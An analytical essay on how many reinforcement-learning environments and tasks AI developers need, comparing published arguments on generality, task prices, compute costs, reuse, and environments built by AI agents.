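Developers might buy environments to make a model better at reasoning in general, to teach it the software that particular jobs require, or to replace tasks it has already mastered. Whether they are buying too many or too few depends on the purpose, because each requires a different number. Published arguments about how many environments are needed seldom separate these purposes, and two of the most detailed come from a company that sells environments.

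### The case for many more

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that an agent learns to cope with unfamiliar rules only by training under many different sets of rules. Adding tasks to one environment improves the agent's average performance there, but does not necessarily improve its average across all the environments it might meet, which is what a general agent needs. For example, an agent that has only used a shop whose search bar understands whole sentences has never had to discover that another shop's search bar accepts only keywords.

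Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different only if the same actions could produce different observations or feedback, so rewriting a shop's hidden code doesn't create a new environment if the shop behaves as before. Their position paper relies on definitions and other researchers' experiments. Zeng and colleagues' results with text puzzles support it, but Zhu and colleagues' results with images show that extra environments can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues largely concede that more tasks may be enough for a product with a stable interface, though they suggest training on slight variations of that interface to make the agent less brittle.

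Barber and Denain cite Kevin Lu for the view that producing more RL environments is one of the main challenges for continued AI progress. In support of this view, Kourabi and Patel note that pretraining could use the whole internet, but RL has no equivalent, and people have to build most of its tasks from scratch. They also report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training. That is good evidence that large-scale RL is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many environments were necessary, because OpenAI was increasing its RL compute at the same time.

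In the boldest forecast, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of the environment company Mechanize expect RL on thousands of varied environments to bring a jump in generality similar to GPT-3's. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each kind of task, while GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

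Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the material needed on DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would take about six years of non-stop work to solve them. With 1,000 times as much RL compute, and the same number of attempts and repetitions per task, a developer would need enough tasks to occupy a person for about 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, which is about a billion five-minute problems or 2.2 million 40-hour tasks.

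This calculation estimates how much material is needed to use a given amount of compute, which may be far more than a model needs to become general. If the developer repeated each task ten times as often, it would need a tenth as much material. The calculation doesn't estimate the number of environments, so "thousands" is a separate guess.

Barnett and colleagues expect much of the material to come from existing software. In what they call replication training, a model writes its own version of a program from a detailed specification, and a grader checks whether the two versions behave identically. They acknowledge that thorough tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need to copy software exactly. They also doubt that these models would be good at management or at planning outside software.

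Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, agrees that RL needs far more data but considers building hundreds of environments a messy way to get it, since nobody knows which skills to train or how to combine them. He proposes instead letting a model reason before it predicts the next words of ordinary web text and rewarding accurate predictions, which would require no environments. But he admits that some words are too easy to predict and others can't be predicted with any amount of reasoning. A web page also doesn't change in response to the model, so predicting its text gives the model no practice in recovering from a bad edit.

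### Fewer, more expensive tasks

Two months after their forecast, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that developers should spend more on each task. A developer pays for a task twice, once to buy it and again to train on it. If training costs much more than the task, saving money on the task makes little sense. The two essays are compatible if tasks become long, because large projects can supply years of work without a billion separate problems.

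They base their compute estimate on the length of an attempt. In August 2025, they saw about 100,000 tokens per attempt on the hardest tasks and expected 500,000 within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, a 500,000-token attempt would cost $7.50. A group of 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400.

At that figure, a task bought for $200 costs $2,600 in total and one bought for $2,000 costs $4,400, so a tenfold difference in price becomes about a 1.7-fold difference in total cost. With $1 million, a developer could buy and train on about 385 of the cheap tasks or 227 of the expensive ones. The expensive ones are the better purchase if a model learns more than 1.7 times as much from each. If the only difference were that some of the cheap tasks were broken and the model learned nothing from them, about 41%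 of the cheap tasks would have to be broken to justify the higher price.

Compute also limits how many cheap tasks a developer can use. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. If each environment contained one task and needed $2,400 of compute, the 10 million would require $24 billion of compute and the 100,000 would require $240 million. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected compute spending on research and development for 2026 at around $19 billion, so even OpenAI couldn't afford to use all 10 million.

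Greenblatt thinks the compute estimate is too high for a typical task, because developers also train on many smaller tasks, often with less reasoning, and because the price charged to customers may be three times what the compute costs the developer. This markup matters less if compute is scarce, since a developer that trains a model gives up the chance to sell that computing time. His own estimate for a hard software task was $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

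A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the post objected that this figure was 10 or 100 times too low. The commenter expected about 10,000 attempts, from 100 training steps with 100 attempts each. But that is the total for a short training run, and one task would get all of those attempts only if the run used no other tasks.

The comparison depends heavily on which estimate is right:

| Compute per task over its lifetime | Basis | Total for a $200 task | Total for a $2,000 task | How much more the expensive task must teach |
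|---|---|---|---|---|
| $43 | Mathematics answers of 9,000 tokens, 64 attempts, five runs | $243 | $2,043 | 8.4 times |
| $480 | 500,000 tokens, one run | $680 | $2,480 | 3.6 times |
| $800 | Erdil and colleagues' estimate without a threefold markup | $1,000 | $2,800 | 2.8 times |
| $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues' estimate | $2,600 | $4,400 | 1.7 times |
| $24,000 | Ten times that estimate | $24,200 | $26,000 | 1.07 times |

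Producing mathematics problems cheaply makes sense unless an expensive problem is many times better. There is a strong case for paying more for a coding task with very long attempts, even if the compute estimate is three times too high.

Erdil and colleagues also expect spending on tasks to rise in proportion to spending on compute. Greenblatt expects developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can order more compute much faster than they can organise people to build good tasks.

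Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers accept its argument, and both essays end by advertising jobs for engineers. Its price forecast has nevertheless held up for one part of the market. It predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and by July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported over $5,000 for a decent coding task. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported lower prices for typical tasks. Greenblatt had thought developers more likely to pay such prices for some excellent tasks than for the average one.

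None of these authors measured how much more a model learns from an expensive task. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest by comparing shallow and deep environments. Tasks in a shallow environment are short and self-contained, while in a deep one an early choice limits what the agent can do later, and the application keeps track of the consequences. The Microsoft researchers trained models on imitations of two websites and tested them on the real ones.

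On the recipe site Allrecipes, the original model completed 80% of tasks. Shallow training lowered this to 75%, and deep training raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, success stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. The amounts of training data were similar but not identical, and with only a few dozen tasks per site, a 5-point change is about two tasks. The models were also trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Still, the Hugging Face result is a reason to ask what an agent can do in a copied website before buying many such copies.

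But Pandya and colleagues report that adding environments kept improving the model after more demonstrations had stopped helping, so their study doesn't support buying only a few environments.

### Whether better environments will speed up progress

Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that replacing poor environments with good ones was unlikely to cause the acceleration in AI progress that some people expected, because better environments had already caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, several of which seem enormous to the people working on them. Progress would slow without the next improvement in environments, so making that improvement may only maintain the usual pace.

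He considered the possibility that developers had only just begun to take environments seriously, but argued that they would have to move people and money from other work that was probably almost as useful. He also doubted that fixing badly managed training runs would matter much, because he estimated that making compute four times as effective is worth only about half a year of ordinary progress.

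The record since then partly supports him. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year Epoch AI measured from September 2024 onwards.

METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time, has grown faster than Greenblatt's simple extrapolation. He had models reaching month-long tasks in three years, which implies a doubling about every six and a half months from GPT-5's level. METR put GPT-5 at about 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, at about 12 hours, which is a doubling every three and a half months. This was not a new acceleration, because METR's January 2026 table shows the horizon doubling about every three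 months since 2024.

Neither measure shows how much of the progress came from environments. Greenblatt's argument is about the speed of progress and doesn't imply that developers are wasting money. If better environments are part of what sustains the trend, a developer that stopped buying them could fall behind.

### How many environments each purpose requires

General reasoning may need fairly few environments. Cheng and colleagues taught a small model to use a sandbox sensibly with at most 1,200 tasks in one kind of environment. Learning to adapt to unfamiliar rules takes more variety. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, performance on new puzzles was still better with 256 environments than with 16. These results make hundreds of varied environments a reasonable investment, but they don't show that general reasoning needs hundreds of thousands.

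The choice of tasks matters too. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. A researcher wanted tasks that share skills, so that training on one helps with others.

The number of environments needed to teach a model particular jobs grows with the number of jobs. Transfer between environments was weak in Xi and colleagues' experiments, so a developer that wants a model to use a certain accounting program should probably train it on that program or a close copy. OpenAI's GDPval test, which Kourabi and Patel describe, covers 44 occupations. If each occupation needed five programs that no other occupation used, the developer would need 220 copies. These would cost $4.4 million at $20,000 each, or $66 million at $300,000 each, the price one interviewee gave for a high-quality copy.

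The tasks would cost much more. At $2,000 each, 1,000 tasks for each program would cost $440 million in total. A budget of $1 billion is therefore believable for wide coverage of office work, though it would be hard to justify for teaching general reasoning.

*Echoverse* shows how much training can help when it covers the applications a model will use. The researchers built ten imitation applications, including email, banking and health records, plus two environments for practising particular controls. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 21,000 successful sessions by GPT-5.4. Its average success rate rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. In the team-chat application, its success rate rose from 8.6% to 46.7%. Most of these tests used applications from training, so the average mainly measures how well the model learned that software.

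Many programs share the same controls, so a developer needs fewer copies of whole programs. Pandya and colleagues noticed that agents often got stuck choosing a date from a calendar. They made 100 small interfaces using six types of date picker, and another 200 for search filters. After training on both, a model's success with unfamiliar types of date picker rose from 34.0% to 57.3%, and its score on a benchmark of real websites rose from 29.5% to 34.3%. The gain on real websites was smaller, but a developer could still teach a common control this way before buying another complete booking site.

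A developer that replaces mastered tasks needs a continuing supply of new ones, so a single total means little. Suppose a developer keeps 20,000 tasks in use and retires each one when the model solves it 70% of the time. If the model reaches that threshold on 5% of the tasks each week, the developer needs 1,000 new tasks a week, or 52,000 a year. The developer needs more if the model learns faster, and needs them for as long as training continues.

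Developers can often find those replacements in environments they already have, and they can buy some tasks before the model is ready for them. One person told Barber and Denain that a mixture might include tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% can become learnable later in training.

### Reuse and obsolescence

How long a task remains useful affects which tasks are worth buying. Erdil and colleagues assume that every task lasts for five training runs. If the model instead masters every task after one run, it has to learn 3.6 times as much from a $2,000 task as from a $200 task to justify the higher price, as the table shows. But expensive tasks may be harder and last longer. If the $200 task lasts for one run and the $2,000 task for five, they cost $680 and $880 per run, including compute. The model then has to learn only about 1.3 times as much from the expensive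 task in each run.

An environment can remain useful after its original tasks become too easy. A copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, is useful until people run out of harder tasks to write for it or the real program changes too much. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. Developers also keep records of earlier attempts at tasks and use them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, so a task that has become too easy for RL can still provide examples for the next model.

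A year's purchases are therefore a poor measure of what one training run needs. A developer that buys 200 website copies this year may use them for several models, while one that buys 50,000 tasks may need to replace many of them before it finishes its next model. Greenblatt adds that methods for producing training data may transfer less well to models several years away than other technical advances do.

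### Environments that AI systems build

If models can build good environments, developers may soon need to buy fewer from people. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that a new class of high-quality environments took engineers a few days to make. He thought models might be able to do most of this work on their own in about three years, and expected them to help substantially before then.

By mid-2026, AI agents were already doing much of the work of building environments. For *Echoverse*, people wrote a few example scenarios and supervised the process, while AI agents wrote the application, its database and its tasks. Other agents then operated the software, traced failures to their cause and repaired them. An application moved to the next stage only after passing at least 95% of its automated checks. According to *The Training Grounds* (2026), *AutoEnv*, which also uses language models to write environments,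 reports an average cost of about $4 per environment.

These cheap environments may still need repair before they are ready to use. When Pandya and colleagues repaired a single environment, the success rate of the model trained on it rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. They found that one faulty control, such as a guest counter that agents couldn't operate, could ruin every task that depended on it. At $4 per environment, the purchase price is trivial compared with the cost of compute, so the main cost to worry about is finding such faults.

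Pandya and colleagues also used five of their environments for RL, which raised the model's held-out score from 58.8% to 68.0%. They didn't compare these environments with ones built by people, so the result doesn't show that agent-built environments are equally good.

In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make old tasks difficult again by altering their environments, while keeping each task's objective and the requirements for completing it. An agent that could open a piece of evidence directly might now have to look up a link and prepare an export first. A later alteration might require it to recover an index before doing either. A program replayed every change and checked that the task was still possible.

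DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate on 105 tasks fell from 82.9% to 60.0% after one round of changes to the tasks, and to 17.1% after two. It was 5.7% on the final versions, which went through up to ten rounds. A developer could stop after one or two rounds to make tasks that a model has mastered usefully difficult again.

Much of the added difficulty seems to come from the tasks' length. On 15 tasks that the researchers examined more closely, the agent used all 50 permitted turns on every altered version and completed none. When the researchers removed the added dependencies, it completed all 15 in an average of 19 turns. A higher turn limit might therefore have raised its success rate considerably. The extra steps also may not resemble the difficulties of real work.

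The altered environments were still useful for training. Jing and colleagues trained three Qwen models to imitate sessions from them, and trained other copies of the models on equal numbers of sessions from ordinary environments. The models trained on sessions from the altered environments scored 7.0 to 14.6 points higher on three unaltered benchmarks. Those sessions were probably longer, however, so the models may have learned from more text. The researchers did not test RL.

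This method is best suited to replacing tasks that a model has already mastered. The altered environments contain the same objectives and facts as the originals, so they can't teach a model to use an accounting program that the developer has never copied.
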